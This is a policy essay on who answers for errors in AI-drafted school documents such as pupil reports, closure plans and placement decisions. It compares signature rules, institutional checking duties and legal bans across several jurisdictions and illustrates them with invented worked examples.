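In terms of use updated in January 2026, the Queensland Department of Education offers its chatbot, Corella, for "composing briefing notes, creating reports", which could mean office reports or pupils' reports. Under the terms, staff should treat Corella's answers as a starting point and always validate them before further use. The department says it is "really sorry" if Corella gives incorrect information and asks users to report the problem, but leaves the checking to them. Teachers can't use Corella for grading, according to Nundah News' *Banyo Researcher Sounds Warning*.

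Queensland's ban on AI grading draws a sensible line between the teacher's judgement and the chatbot's help. The teacher decides that the pupil has earned a C, and the chatbot may help her explain why. The line is less clear in New South Wales if the same chatbot helps mark the assignment and then drafts the comment. The teacher is still responsible for the judgement, but she may have made very little of it herself.

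Even in Queensland, though, a change in wording can change the judgement. A teacher might write that a boy "sometimes contributes to discussions" and ask a chatbot for a smoother sentence. If it returns "regularly contributes to discussions", his parents will think he contributes more often than she meant, even though she asked only for help with style.

### Where the person's work begins and ends

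Washington State's Office of Superintendent of Public Instruction recommends a sequence it calls "human, AI, human". A person first works out what she wants to ask or say, the AI produces something, and a person then reflects on the result, edits it and makes sure she understands it. This sequence fits the signature rule well because the person whose name goes on the document does the last step.

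England's Department for Education built the *Correspondence Drafter* to help its staff answer about 1,000 outside queries a month, and it expects the finished version to deal with 80% of them. A staff member asks for a draft, and the tool writes one from a pack of briefing documents. When she is happy with the draft, she accepts it, pastes it into a new email and checks it again before sending. She can compare the draft with the briefing documents, but because she does both checks herself, if she doesn't know a figure is out of date at the first check, she probably won't know at the second.

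A teacher who writes down what she has seen a pupil do before the AI drafts the report can check the draft against her notes. If she types only "Year 5, good at maths, friendly", the AI has to fill in the rest of the paragraph, and she has no notes to check it against.

### One report comment, line by line

In an invented example, a teacher gives a chatbot these notes: "Maya, Year 5. Good at fractions but rushes. Reading fine. Water project went well. Homework OK." She asks for a warm, personal comment and gets this:

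> Maya has made excellent progress in mathematics and can now add fractions with different denominators. She reads fluently and especially enjoys historical fiction. She led her group confidently in our science project on water quality. Maya always completes her homework. Her next step is to check her work for careless mistakes.

If the teacher reads the comment for tone, she will find nothing wrong, because it is kind and clear, uses the right name and sounds like her. To find out whether it is true, she has to check each claim separately.

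| Claim | Evidence to look at | What reading for tone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maya has made excellent progress in mathematics | Her test marks from the start and end of the semester | She got 17 out of 20 both times, so she is strong but her marks have not improved |
| She can add fractions with different denominators | Her workbook | The class has only added fractions with the same denominator |
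| She reads fluently | The teacher's latest notes from hearing her read | Nothing, because the claim is true |
| She enjoys historical fiction | Her reading log, or Maya herself | She has read almost nothing but books about horses |
| She led her group | Notes from the project lessons and the group's plan | Another girl led the group, and Maya drew the graphs |
| She always completes her homework | The homework record | She missed four of 16 pieces |
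| Her mistakes are careless | The three questions she got wrong in the last test | All three came from the same misunderstanding of place value |

A detail like the historical fiction makes a comment feel personal. FLANZ's *Using AI to write school reports* (2025), advice from a New Zealand association for flexible learning, explains that families read reports to learn about a child's own strengths and next steps, not to read generic phrases. That's a good reason to ask for specific comments, but a chatbot given five short notes doesn't have the specifics, so it is more likely to invent details when the teacher asks it to be more personal.

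The last claim went wrong differently because it began with the teacher, who had written that Maya rushes. The chatbot turned this into careless mistakes, but the test shows that the teacher's explanation was wrong. This is the most harmful error in the comment, because Maya's parents will tell her to slow down when she needs someone to explain place value again. The signature rule handles this well because the teacher answers for the sentence, so nobody has to work out how much of the mistake was hers and how much was the chatbot's.

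Checking every line of a draft comment would still not reveal what it leaves out. Suppose Maya stopped sitting with her friends in April, but the teacher forgot to put this in her notes, so the comment doesn't mention it. Maya's parents would probably rather know this than how she is doing with fractions. To catch the omission, the teacher has to think about Maya before reading the draft.

She could check some of the claims from memory, but probably not the ones about marks or homework. With seven claims in each comment, a class of 28 means 196 claims to check, so how long checking takes matters a great deal.

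### When the signer can't check

Maya's teacher is well placed to check because she has taught Maya all semester and keeps the records. Many signers are in a worse position. A music teacher may see 300 pupils for one lesson a week each. A replacement teacher who arrives a month before reports are due has to rely on someone else's notes, if there are any. A head who signs a plan for a pupil with special needs can confirm the child's age and class but may not know whether a speech target is suitable. The English department's remark about sense-checking counts against the rule here, because a signer who lacks the relevant knowledge has nothing to compare the output with, so her signature gives the school someone to blame for an error but does not provide a check.

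The other common objection is that the person who signs may not have chosen the tool. The NSW department owns NSWEduChat, makes it free for every public school and calls it the "safest and most cost-effective" tool of its kind available to them, but the teacher who uses it must catch its errors. In England, the teachers' magazine Tes reported that the Department for Education's training materials show how AI could write a letter to parents about head lice, and also tell teachers always to check for accuracy. Third Space Learning cites 2026 figures in which half of teachers said their school had no AI policy, and 2025 figures in which most said they had not had adequate training. A junior teacher could easily take the blame for a choice that managers or ministers made, much as operators do in Elish's moral crumple zones.

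Some authorities have partly met this objection. In New South Wales, an executive leadership group is accountable for the department's AI policy, guidance and tools, according to the NSW Department of Education's *Artificial intelligence in education*. That group therefore answers for the choice of chatbot, although a teacher who missed an error would presumably still have to show that the chatbot or the guidance was at fault. The Department of Education (Northern Ireland)'s *Guidance for education professionals on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines mandatory training before staff use the tools with "enhanced disciplinary and safeguarding procedures" for misuse. Training staff first is fairer than disciplining them for something nobody taught them, but it would still be harsh to discipline a trained teacher for misuse if they checked carefully and missed an error.

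Defenders of the signature rule reply that nobody should sign what they cannot verify. An electrician doesn't certify wiring he hasn't inspected, however busy he is, and the customer would be worse off if he did. Likewise, a teacher who can't tell whether Maya led her group should delete the claim. If she has no time to check an AI-written comment, she can write a shorter one from what she knows. The reply is stronger than it may sound, because refusing to sign also puts pressure on managers, who can ignore unchecked reports for years but have to deal with a pile of unsigned ones on the day they are due.

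For most pupil reports I think this is right as far as it goes, but it assumes that the signer is free to refuse.

A new teacher on a temporary contract, with reports due on Friday, may fear losing her job if she hands in only half of them. The English rule makes her responsible but gives her no right to more time or to the records she needs. She may be formally allowed to reject the output but unable to do so in practice.

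The reply also depends on her knowing what she is signing. Suppliers can add AI features to software that a school already uses, and the NSW department tries to disable such features until it has reviewed them. In a school with no such review, a deputy head might sign a summary of attendance data without realising that AI wrote it, and so have no particular reason to doubt it. A teacher can verify an automated essay score only by marking the essay again, so for these scores the advice not to sign amounts to advice not to use the software.

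The reply fails most clearly for long documents written by many people. No director can personally verify a 60-page closure plan with its budget, enrolment forecasts and bibliography, and if she signed only what she had verified herself, the district could never adopt a plan. She has to rely on other people's checks, so her signature can reasonably mean that she made sure competent people checked each part and had time to do it. To do that, she needs staff, hours and a record of who checked what.

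## The view that the institution must organise the checking and own the result

On the institutional view, the school, district, council or ministry that issues a document must organise the checking and answer for the result, whoever drafted or signed it. A director who signs a long plan because others have checked it depends on the district to assign those checks and pay for the time they take.

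### Why responsibility should follow control

A planning officer controls what she pastes into a draft, but her employer sets the Friday deadline, provides a chatbot without access to research journals, and gives the adviser one afternoon to read 60 pages. If the employer disciplines her for including a false study and changes nothing else, the next officer will work to the same deadline with the same chatbot.

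In the hypothetical merger plan, the false study was far less likely to go unnoticed if three people checked independently than if two of them relied on the officer's check. The officer can't arrange those independent checks because she has no authority over how the adviser and the director spend their time. The district can arrange them by making each check part of somebody's job.

The institution can also spot a pattern in errors that each person might dismiss as bad luck. Suppose a chatbot garbles a reference for a transport officer, a head teacher and a clerk in the same month. None of them has much reason to suspect the tool, but an office that collects errors could warn everyone or withdraw the tool.

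Another argument for this view is fairness. The employer largely decides how staff use the time AI saves. If it fills all of that time with new work and leaves staff to do the checking in the evening, it keeps the benefit and passes the risk to them.

Finally, the institution is often the only party that can correct an error, as when Tromsø's chief executive stopped the consultation. On this view, the officer can still be held responsible, just as a bus company that answers to its passengers for a crash can still dismiss a driver who was texting.

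### What the institution would have to set up

The simplest arrangement is to give each document a named owner who knows who wrote each part, who has checked it and what is still unresolved. This should prevent another dispute like Newfoundland's. The owner has to be one person, because a parent who is told to contact "the planning team" still doesn't know whom to ask.

A register lists the AI tools that staff may use and what they may use each one for. It needs to specify uses because a chatbot that is suitable for a newsletter could be unsuitable for a letter excluding a pupil. The register should also cover AI features that suppliers add to software the school already has.

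Review levels match the amount of checking to the harm an error could do. If an institution demands the same thorough review for everything, staff will probably skim everything. A district might let the drafter of a newsletter check the names and dates herself, but have a colleague who knows the subject compare a risk assessment with the records. For a school closure or other high-stakes decision, someone other than the drafter would check every factual claim before a senior officer signed. The level must depend on how the output is used, so an attendance chart made for a newsletter needs the stricter check if it is later used as evidence for a closure.

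A separate person checks the sources because a drafter tends to read what she meant to write rather than what she wrote. The checker opens each source, compares it with the sentence that cites it, and notes what else in the document depends on that sentence. This takes days for a document as long as the Education Accord, and somebody has to schedule that time for the checker.

A record of AI use identifies the passages and figures that AI produced and keeps the unedited output. Such a record would probably have settled the disputes in Newfoundland and Scotland over AI's part in the errors. Before publication, it also shows the checker which passages are most likely to contain invented sources. The drafter has to make the record while working, because two months later she won't remember which sentences the chatbot wrote. Saved output may include pupils' details, so the institution also needs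 to set a date for deleting it.

Disclosure gives readers outside the institution some of the same information. A reader who knows that AI compiled a bibliography has a reason to doubt that anyone read the works in it. But a parent doesn't learn much from the words "produced with the help of AI". She would learn more from a note that AI summarised the consultation responses and that two officers then read every response and corrected the summary.

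Approval by a board or governors should ensure that people other than the officials who drafted a document question it before it becomes policy.

A correction procedure sets out whom to tell about an error, how soon that person must reply, and who reconsiders any decision that relied on the false statement. It is meant to prevent cases like the one in Alaska, where officials quietly replaced the references without correcting the claim.

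### What governments have adopted

Scotland has written many of these arrangements into national guidance. The government developed the guidance with the Educational Institute of Scotland, a teaching union, and Holyrood's *Schools given new guidance of use of AI in the classroom* (2026) dates its release to 25 March. Under the Scottish Government's core principles, AI "must not make decisions on behalf of teachers or schools". Schools and councils must update their digital policies in consultation with unions, pupils and parents. Teachers may decide whether to use AI, within the limits set by their council. The Scottish Government also expects each council to write its own AI policy, and asks schools to consider how to tell parents about the AI that schools use.

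The guidance is non-statutory, so it doesn't create new legal duties despite its repeated "must". The section on personal data has more force because it restates existing law. Councils are the data controllers, so they are legally responsible for how their schools collect and use personal data. Independent and grant-aided schools are responsible for their own. The Scottish Government tells councils to complete an impact assessment before they introduce a high-risk tool, keep records of data processing that involves AI, and make sure they can correct or delete personal data in the system. These duties would cover a false statement about Maya in her school report, but mostly not a fabricated study in a plan to close her school, because data protection law concerns information about identifiable people.

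The Scottish guidance is also inconsistent about whether AI may make decisions. Its core principles bar this, yet its data-protection section requires human oversight where AI makes decisions that significantly affect people, such as those on grading and progression. Perhaps that section only describes what the law requires if someone lets AI make a decision despite the principles. A council writing its own policy would have to settle whether AI may make such decisions.

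At least one council has an explicit local rule. Scottish Borders Council's *Guidelines & Documentation* states that AI use in the council's schools "must align with local authority policy, national expectations and professional standards". An employer can enforce a rule like that more easily than a government can enforce voluntary guidance. But a duty to follow a policy is only as specific as the policy, and a head still needs to know who will check each document, such as the minutes of a meeting.

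England's Department for Education gives school leaders more practical advice in *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2025). It tells them to draw up a list of approved tools with their data protection officer, IT lead and a link governor (a governing board member who takes on a particular subject). They should read each tool's terms and conditions first, and they can block unapproved tools on the school's network. The department also suggests setting up an AI steering group and monitoring or auditing the school's use of AI.

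The phrases the department treats as reassuring in a tool's terms all concern data, such as a promise that the supplier won't use prompts to train its model. A chatbot could meet all of these terms and still invent a citation. The toolkit also describes a risk that checking facts wouldn't reveal, which is that a school may infringe copyright if it publishes an AI-written policy that draws on another school's policy without permission.

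The Department for Education's most useful advice on accountability is that leaders should "make judgements about how well equipped your staff are to check the outputs". It warns that trainees and new teachers may not be ready. A head who gives a trainee a chatbot and 30 reports to write has arguably made a mistake before any report is written. The department also says that no decision that could harm a pupil's outcomes, such as a final mark or a refused admission, should rest purely on AI without human review.

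The new modules on administrative tasks, released in 2026, add rules for particular documents. Schools Week reports that final decisions and responsibility for risk assessments and safeguarding policy must stay with the school. Staff should check AI summaries of meetings before sharing them, and everyone at the meeting should know that AI will process what they say. For translated materials, the developers want a fluent speaker to check the text where possible. Otherwise, they suggest translating it back into English with several tools, which may expose a gross mistake but isn't strictly a human check.

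Neither the toolkit nor the modules are legally binding, so a school could adopt the list of approved tools but skip the audit for lack of time.

Of these governments, only Ontario has put an institutional duty to account for AI into a statute that covers school boards. The Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024) contains the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act. Its definition of AI includes systems that generate content, predictions or recommendations, and using a publicly available system counts as use. A principal who drafts a policy with a free chatbot would therefore be using AI under the Act.

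The Act provides for much of what the institution must do under this view. Public bodies within its scope must inform the public about their use of AI, "develop and implement an accountability framework" and manage the risks. In some circumstances they must also make sure an individual oversees the AI system. Regulations can specify who has which role and what documentation the body must keep.

But these duties apply only to the bodies and circumstances that regulations name. The province filed two regulations under the Act in March 2026, but neither dealt with AI, according to Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), a database entry from September, classifies the Act as binding but still says its expected benefits depend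 on whether the government approves regulations. The "binding" classification therefore does not mean that an Ontario school board already has to check its AI output under this law.

School boards took on other duties on 1 July 2026. According to the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page, they must name a cyber security contact, assess their own cyber security every two years, and report critical incidents within 72 hours of confirming them. Hicks Morley adds that the contact must be a senior manager with the authority to make decisions. These duties are close to requiring a named owner, a regular audit and an error report with a deadline. The government evidently considers such duties workable for school boards, but the Act does not require a board that finds invented research in its closure plan to report it.

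Boards must also give notice when they share a pupil's digital information with outside software. The notice goes to the parent if the pupil is under 16, and to the pupil if they are 16 or 17. From it, a family would learn that a company has the child's data, but not whether AI wrote the child's report. Ontario has a separate directive on responsible AI use, but it applies to ministries and provincial agencies. School boards may draw on it but are not bound by it.

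Even if AI regulations are made, the Government of Ontario has limited how they could help people outside the institution. The Act creates no private duty of care, which someone could sue for breaching. Failure to comply also doesn't affect the validity of a decision, so if a school board broke the AI rules when deciding to close a school, that wouldn't make the closure invalid under the Act.

Newfoundland has gone less far. After the false citations in Deloitte's health workforce plan were revealed, the premier's office told reporters by email that it would seek to create guidelines on AI in the public service, and promised "strict review, human verification, and transparent quality controls", according to CTV News. The email doesn't bind anyone, but "transparent" controls would be a real improvement if they meant publishing who had checked what.

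The Deloitte case also shows that a register covering only an institution's own staff will miss AI use by its consultants. The firm told CTV News that AI had not written the report but had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". A government that owns the result has to find out what its consultants used AI for, and should require them to disclose this when it hires them.

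### A closure proposal from draft to vote

In another invented example, a district proposes to close Millbrook, a primary school with 140 pupils, and move them to a larger school. The person writing the proposal uses a chatbot to draft four statements: closure will save $640,000 a year; pupils' journeys will lengthen by 13 minutes on average; a study found that changing schools did not harm pupils' results; and most of the 312 responses to the consultation were about traffic.

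The source checker comes from another department and has two days for the job. She finds that $640,000 is the total cost of running Millbrook. Of this, $410,000 pays for staff who will move with the pupils. New buses will cost $60,000. The saving is 640,000 − 410,000 − 60,000 = $170,000, just over a quarter of the figure in the draft. The study exists, but it covers only secondary schools. The 13-minute figure matches the transport table, so she approves it.

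She also reads 30 of the consultation responses, chosen at random, and finds the AI summary fair. If a tenth of the responses had raised a point that the summary left out, her sample would have missed it only about 4% of the time. But three families wrote that their children use wheelchairs and the larger school has no lift, and a random sample of 30 would miss all three responses about 74% of the time. Reading all 312 responses at a minute each would take a little over five hours, which is not much for a decision to close a school. The accountable officer, the senior official who signs the proposal, can order the full reading and find someone to do it.

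The average increase in journey time is correct but misleading. The journey grows by four minutes for 100 pupils and by 35 minutes for the 40 who live in outlying villages, so the average is (100 × 4 + 40 × 35) ÷ 140, or about 13 minutes. Someone checking the figure against its source won't necessarily notice the problem, because the two match. A board member who represents one of the villages probably will notice it if she has the transport table.

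| Person or body | Must record | Entry for Millbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Which passages AI drafted, the unedited output, and the source for each claim | AI drafted the passages on savings, journeys, research and consultation |
| Source checker | The source she opened for each claim, what she found, and what she did not check | Saving wrong; study covers secondary schools only; 282 responses unread |
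| Accountable officer | How she resolved each problem, who had time to check what, and whether the recommendation still stands | Ordered a full reading of the responses; reconsidered the closure with a saving of $170,000 |
| Elected board | The questions members asked, the answers, and the facts on which the decision rests | Asked about the longest journeys and the lift; voted after seeing both answers |

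The board may still close Millbrook, perhaps because the roof needs replacing. If a parent later shows that the transport table used an old bus timetable, the district can check the board's record to see whether journey times were one of its reasons, and so whether it has to correct a number or reopen the decision.

### Diluted responsibility, formal approval and the effects of disclosure

When several parties share the work, each may feel less responsible. Under Scotland's guidance, teachers choose whether to use AI, and councils approve the tools and are responsible for the data. According to Computer Weekly's *Scottish government publishes AI guidance for schools*, schools and the national education system are responsible for the impact of their own AI systems. Each of these parties could refer a complaining parent to another.

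Giving each person a separate task reduces this danger, because "check the research claims in chapter three" is harder to leave to a colleague than "review the plan". The institution can also answer to the parent first and work out afterwards who made the mistake. But if a district pays a fine, the money may come out of its pupils' education, and the managers who set the impossible deadline may not notice. For institutional responsibility to change anything, the consequences have to reach someone who can change the deadline.

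Approval can also become a formality. When Alaska's board adopted its cellphone resolution, the state education department's announcement, *State Board of Education Approves Cell Phone Model Policy Resolution* (2024), said the resolution was supported by "substantial research". Even the corrected version of the resolution had errors. The board's vote gave the research claims more authority but was not a further check on them. Board members understandably mostly ask whether a policy is a good idea and assume that staff have read the sources.

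Boards can check sources better without becoming research offices. In Tromsø, a newspaper could trace only seven of the 18 sources. A board member who picked three at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding all three (7/18 × 6/17 × 5/16 ≈ 0.04). A spot check like this works well on a very bad list but poorly on one like the Education Accord's, which had few known false entries. For a document like that, the board would do better to ask for the source checker's record and refuse to vote without it.

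NASBE, the US association of state boards of education, reports that Louisiana's board voted in October 2025 to set up an AI committee to promote safe and thoughtful use of AI in schools. Such a committee could design good levels of review, but it won't catch a false figure in next month's budget unless someone also has the job of checking the budget.

Disclosure is a harder problem because it may reduce trust in the school. A parent who reads that AI helped with her son's report may discount all of it, including what his teacher learned from watching him for months. If schools lose trust by admitting they use AI, staff will have a reason to hide it. The four document cases can't show how large this effect is, since readers learned about the AI and the errors at roughly the same time. People in Tromsø, for example, might have accepted an AI-assisted plan if all 18 of its sources had been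 real.

Failing to disclose the use of AI is also risky. In Alaska and Scotland, officials disclosed it only after outsiders had asked questions or found errors, and by then the disclosure looked like an admission of wrongdoing. Undisclosed use may go unnoticed more often than these scandals suggest, but that is a poor reason for a public body to keep it quiet.

A label can also excuse carelessness. "This document may contain AI errors" leaves readers to do the checking, though they have less time than the council and usually no access to its records. Education Scotland's note that it had used AI to edit its papers had a similar weakness, because it didn't identify which references readers should doubt. The institution should therefore disclose who checked the AI output and against what, and disclosure should never reduce its obligations if the check fails. An internal record is probably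 enough for a newsletter, but readers of a closure plan or a decision about a pupil need the disclosure because they may be the last people able to find the error.

Small schools have a more practical objection. A village school with a head and three teachers has nobody spare to check sources, and its head may be the author, owner and accountable officer at once. The Department for Education suggests smaller schools form an AI working group with other schools or through their trust or local authority. Two heads in such a group could check each other's policies, but they could less easily swap plans for named pupils.

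It is also unclear how often schools follow their own arrangements. Schools Week reports more than 44,000 downloads of the English guidance, which shows interest but not whether any school has assigned a source checker. Leaders rate their own current practice in the English toolkit's audit, and a head who has written a good policy may well overrate how closely her staff follow it. Newfoundland's AI policy did not keep the false references out of the Education Accord. A better test would be to ask a district for the record of who checked each of 20 recent documents.

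## The view that some documents and decisions should not be left to AI at all

Supporters of a third view want the law to reserve a task or decision to people where an error would be grave, hard to see or hard to reverse. They think a promise to check is too weak in these cases, because a district can name a checker for every document and still allow that person only ten minutes to check a plan that needs two hours. They accept that risk for newsletters and trip itineraries.

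Placing a pupil with a disability can have all three features. A pupil put in the wrong class may lose a year of suitable teaching. Her parents may never find out, because nobody can know how she would have done in a different class, and moving her later would not restore the lost year. The false sources in Tromsø were much easier to deal with, because anyone could look up the titles and the municipality could stop the consultation before any school closed.

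Stricter checking wouldn't fully resolve this worry, because the checker starts from what the AI has already written. As with the invented report comment on Maya, reading a draft line by line won't show what it leaves out. Panel members who have read an AI's recommendation can't easily work out what they would have thought without it.

Some supporters would hold this view even if AI made no errors. They think a school owes a family a decision by someone who has considered their child, has reasons and can change her mind when they argue with her. These supporters often back the same rules as people who object only to AI's mistakes, but the two groups would disagree about when to repeal them, because only the second group should change its view as the software improves.

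Some existing rules ban AI from drafting a document, some bar it from being the main basis of a decision, and others allow it only if a professional reviews the result.

### Victoria bans AI from writing pupil reports

In the Australian state of Victoria, the Department of Education's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* policy requires schools to direct staff not to use generative AI tools to "directly" write pupils' reports, judge their progress or communicate with them or their parents. The department last updated the policy in June 2024, and the ban was still in force in September 2026.

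The department's stated concern is that AI should not "replace the unique voice and professional judgement of teachers and school leaders". The ban therefore covers accurate reports as well as false ones, and goes further than the risk of grave errors would justify. It seems to cover even the letter about head lice that English training materials suggest writing with AI, at least if the school sends the chatbot's text unedited.

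The word "directly" leaves room for some uses of AI. Virtual School Victoria, a government school that teaches online, tells its teachers in its *VSV AI Policy 2025* (2025) not to use AI to "generate the content of student reports", but lets them use it to help review comments they have written. The teacher who typed five short notes about Maya and asked for a warm, personal comment would break this rule, but she could write the comment herself and ask AI whether it was clear. She would still have to remove everything that identifies Maya, because the state policy also bars staff from entering pupils' names, reports or assessment data into these tools.

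### Oklahoma bars AI as the "primary basis" of a decision

The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), or Senate Bill 1734, took effect on 1 July 2026. It bars schools from using AI tools as the "primary basis" for grading or disciplining pupils, for deciding which class they join or whether they repeat a year, or for "other high-stakes educational decisions". An educator or authorised employee must also review what classroom AI tools produce before anyone uses it in assessment or decision-making. School employees remain responsible for the decision and can't delegate that responsibility to an AI system or its supplier.

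Oklahoma is one of 13 US states with a law on AI in education, according to *Building the airplane while it's flying*, an HPPR news report on how districts are applying the law. The bill's sponsor, Senator Ally Seifried, told the reporter that AI should support educators and not replace them.

The Act does not define "primary basis" or "high-stakes". The Oklahoma State Department of Education's *Guidance and Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence in Oklahoma K-12 Schools* (2026) defines a high-stakes decision as one with a material impact on a pupil's educational record. The department calls this definition statutory, but the Act contains no such wording. The department also interprets the ban as covering special-education evaluations and IEP decisions. That interpretation is sensible, since those decisions matter at least as much as a grade, but a court would have to base it on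 the words "other high-stakes educational decisions".

The department doesn't explain "primary" either. It lets staff use AI to gather evidence or draft an initial assessment, provided that a qualified person makes the final determination. Its test for AI detectors, which guess whether a chatbot wrote a pupil's essay, is weaker than the Act's. It tells districts not to use them as the *sole* basis for discipline. A school that relied mostly on a detector and partly on suspicion would follow that advice and probably still break the law, though the Act sets no penalty.

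### England asks for a significant professional review

England's Department for Education allows schools to use AI for statutory plans if the work gets significant professional review. *Use cases of generative AI in education* (2025, updated May 2026), the department's training module for school staff, lists "writing or finalising statutory documents such as EHCP contributions without significant professional review" as an inappropriate use of AI. The review condition is easy to overlook. Schools Week opened its account of the module by telling leaders not to let AI write EHCPs, and mentioned the review only further down.

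The department sets some of its other limits without this condition. It says staff should not use generative AI to decide whether a pupil has a special educational need, to determine a pupil's provision or placement, to make summative judgements such as final grades, or to predict a pupil's attainment.

Drafting is hard to separate from deciding in an EHCP because the wording is often the decision. Suppose a therapist recommends 45 minutes of speech therapy a week, and a chatbot shortens this to "regular speech therapy". The new phrase sounds supportive but leaves the council free to provide almost nothing, even though nobody decided to cut the therapy. For a review to be meaningful, the reviewer has to compare every sentence about provision with the professional advice behind it and know why the 45 minutes matter.

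The module is also for schools and colleges, but councils write the finished plans. In *Artificial Intelligence in Education and EHC Plans*, the barristers de Coverley and Hirschmann (2025) describe a trial in Somerset and a system in Stoke-on-Trent that extracts information from documents such as psychologists' reports and writes it into a plan. They doubt that AI can make all the fine-tuned decisions an accurate plan needs, and they expect legal challenges where officials have not applied their minds to the evidence. A council's tool might also reword a contribution that a school has carefully reviewed.

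### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act doesn't ban AI from grading or placement. It classes these uses as high-risk and attaches duties to them. The list of high-risk uses in education, part of which Limante (2026) reproduces, has four entries:

- deciding on access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating what people have learned;
- assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access;
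- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The European Commission considers some AI systems used in education high-risk because they may determine the course of a person's education and career. On its interpretation, a system can be high-risk even if its output is called a recommendation. Its examples include tools that recommend a beginner, intermediate or advanced class to educators, software that suggests placements for pupils with special needs, and marking systems that only propose a grade. A calculator that averages marks a teacher has already given is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task.

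One of the Commission's exemptions is harder to defend. If the person supervising an online test suspects a pupil of cheating and uses an AI system to confirm it or rule it out, the Commission treats the system as improving a human activity that is already complete. But the supervisor has only a suspicion at that point, and a report that the pupil's keystrokes are consistent with cheating could easily turn it into an accusation.

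The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May and may still change them. In its *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025), the AI Accountability Lab had asked the Commission to clarify undefined terms and how the education clause fits with data protection law. A school closure plan with invented sources falls outside the list whatever the final wording, because it doesn't admit, assess or place an individual pupil.

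Article 14 of the Act, one of two that deal with human oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that they can remain aware of it.

Article 26 requires the body that uses the system, such as a school or a ministry, to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The body must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The requirements for authority and support could matter most in schools. A teacher who needs the head's permission to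 overrule a score lacks that authority, and having 150 scores to review by Friday would arguably leave a teacher without enough support.

These duties don't apply to schools yet. The National Law Review reports that the EU has moved their starting date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so a school that uses software to place pupils in the summer of 2027 will do so before they begin.

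### When a decision is solely automated

Under Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), pupils, like everyone else, have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise the decision. In a recital, the legislators added that such a decision should not concern a child, though regulators don't treat this as an absolute ban.

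Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a school could have avoided it by having a clerk approve each decision with a click. Europe's data protection authorities ruled this out in their guidelines on automated decisions, last revised in 2018, which require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test in statute, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

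In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had turned her down. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved two separate companies, so it doesn't transfer directly to a school that runs its own software. But it suggests that having a person make the final decision isn't enough if that person nearly always follows the score.

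### A placement decided in two minutes

In an invented example, a district's panel has one hour to place 30 pupils for the next school year, or two minutes each. Software recommends a special class for Samir, who is 11, instead of an ordinary class with an assistant. The panel reads the recommendation and the three reasons listed under it, nobody objects, and the chair signs.

The district can't show that AI wasn't the primary basis for the decision just by pointing out that the panel reviewed the output and had the final word. That is roughly what Oklahoma's Act means by a "human-in-the-loop", but the Act requires this review separately from its ban on using AI as the primary basis. If a review and a signature were enough to satisfy the ban, the ban would add nothing.

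The district might argue instead that the real basis was Samir's test marks, which the software had used. But the panel never looked at them. It doesn't know that he took the spring test the day after he came out of hospital, so it can't tell whether the software gave that test too much weight.

A better test is whether the panel would have agreed just as quickly if the software had recommended the ordinary class. If so, the software's recommendation determined the decision and was in practice its primary basis. The panel would also struggle to show meaningful involvement under the GDPR, because its members didn't consider all the relevant data, even though they had the authority to change the decision.

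A two-minute discussion is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the panel left the decision to the software. If Samir's teacher and a psychologist had both assessed him before the software did, both had suggested the special class, and the panel had read their reports the evening before, two minutes might be enough. A panel that spent 40 minutes discussing the software's summary but opened no other record would have a weaker claim to have made the decision itself.

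To show that people decided, the district needs evidence of what they knew and thought independently of the software.

| Evidence | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's recommendation, dated before she saw the software's | She formed her own opinion | She may have guessed what the software would recommend |
| A list of the records each panel member opened | Members had something to compare the recommendation with | Opening a file is not the same as reading it |
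| Written reasons that include facts missing from the AI output | Somebody weighed more than the output | A chatbot may have written the reasons |
| The number of recommendations the panel rejected | The panel can disagree and sometimes does | A low number may mean that the software is accurate |
| Results from practice cases with a deliberately wrong recommendation | Whether members notice a bad one | Members may take more care if they suspect a test |

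The number of rejections is more informative when compared with the teachers' earlier opinions. Suppose the teachers agreed with the software about 24 of the 30 pupils, and the panel followed the software for all 30, so it sided with the software in all six disagreements. If the panel were equally likely to side with either, this would happen about once in 64 times (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). The panel may have had a good reason each time, but it should record those six reasons.

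The Oklahoma State Department of Education suggests that districts ask suppliers whether a tool keeps a log, which can't be altered, of AI outputs and the outcomes that people confirmed. Such a log would make the count easy, but it wouldn't contain the reasons.

### Hidden use, lost help and human error

Critics of bans think they push AI use out of sight. A teacher in Victoria with 28 reports due on Monday can use a chatbot on her own phone, and her principal will find it hard to prove. Karen Leonard, who directs the AI office in Oklahoma's education department, considers AI detectors so unreliable that schools shouldn't use them. The teacher also can't ask a colleague to check the text without admitting how she wrote it, so a ban may mean that she still uses AI but no colleague checks the text. HPPR found a gap between rules and practice in Oklahoma, though it involved pupils rather than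 staff. Under state guidelines, adults should supervise pupils who use AI, but several district leaders said pupils could reach AI tools on school devices outside school.

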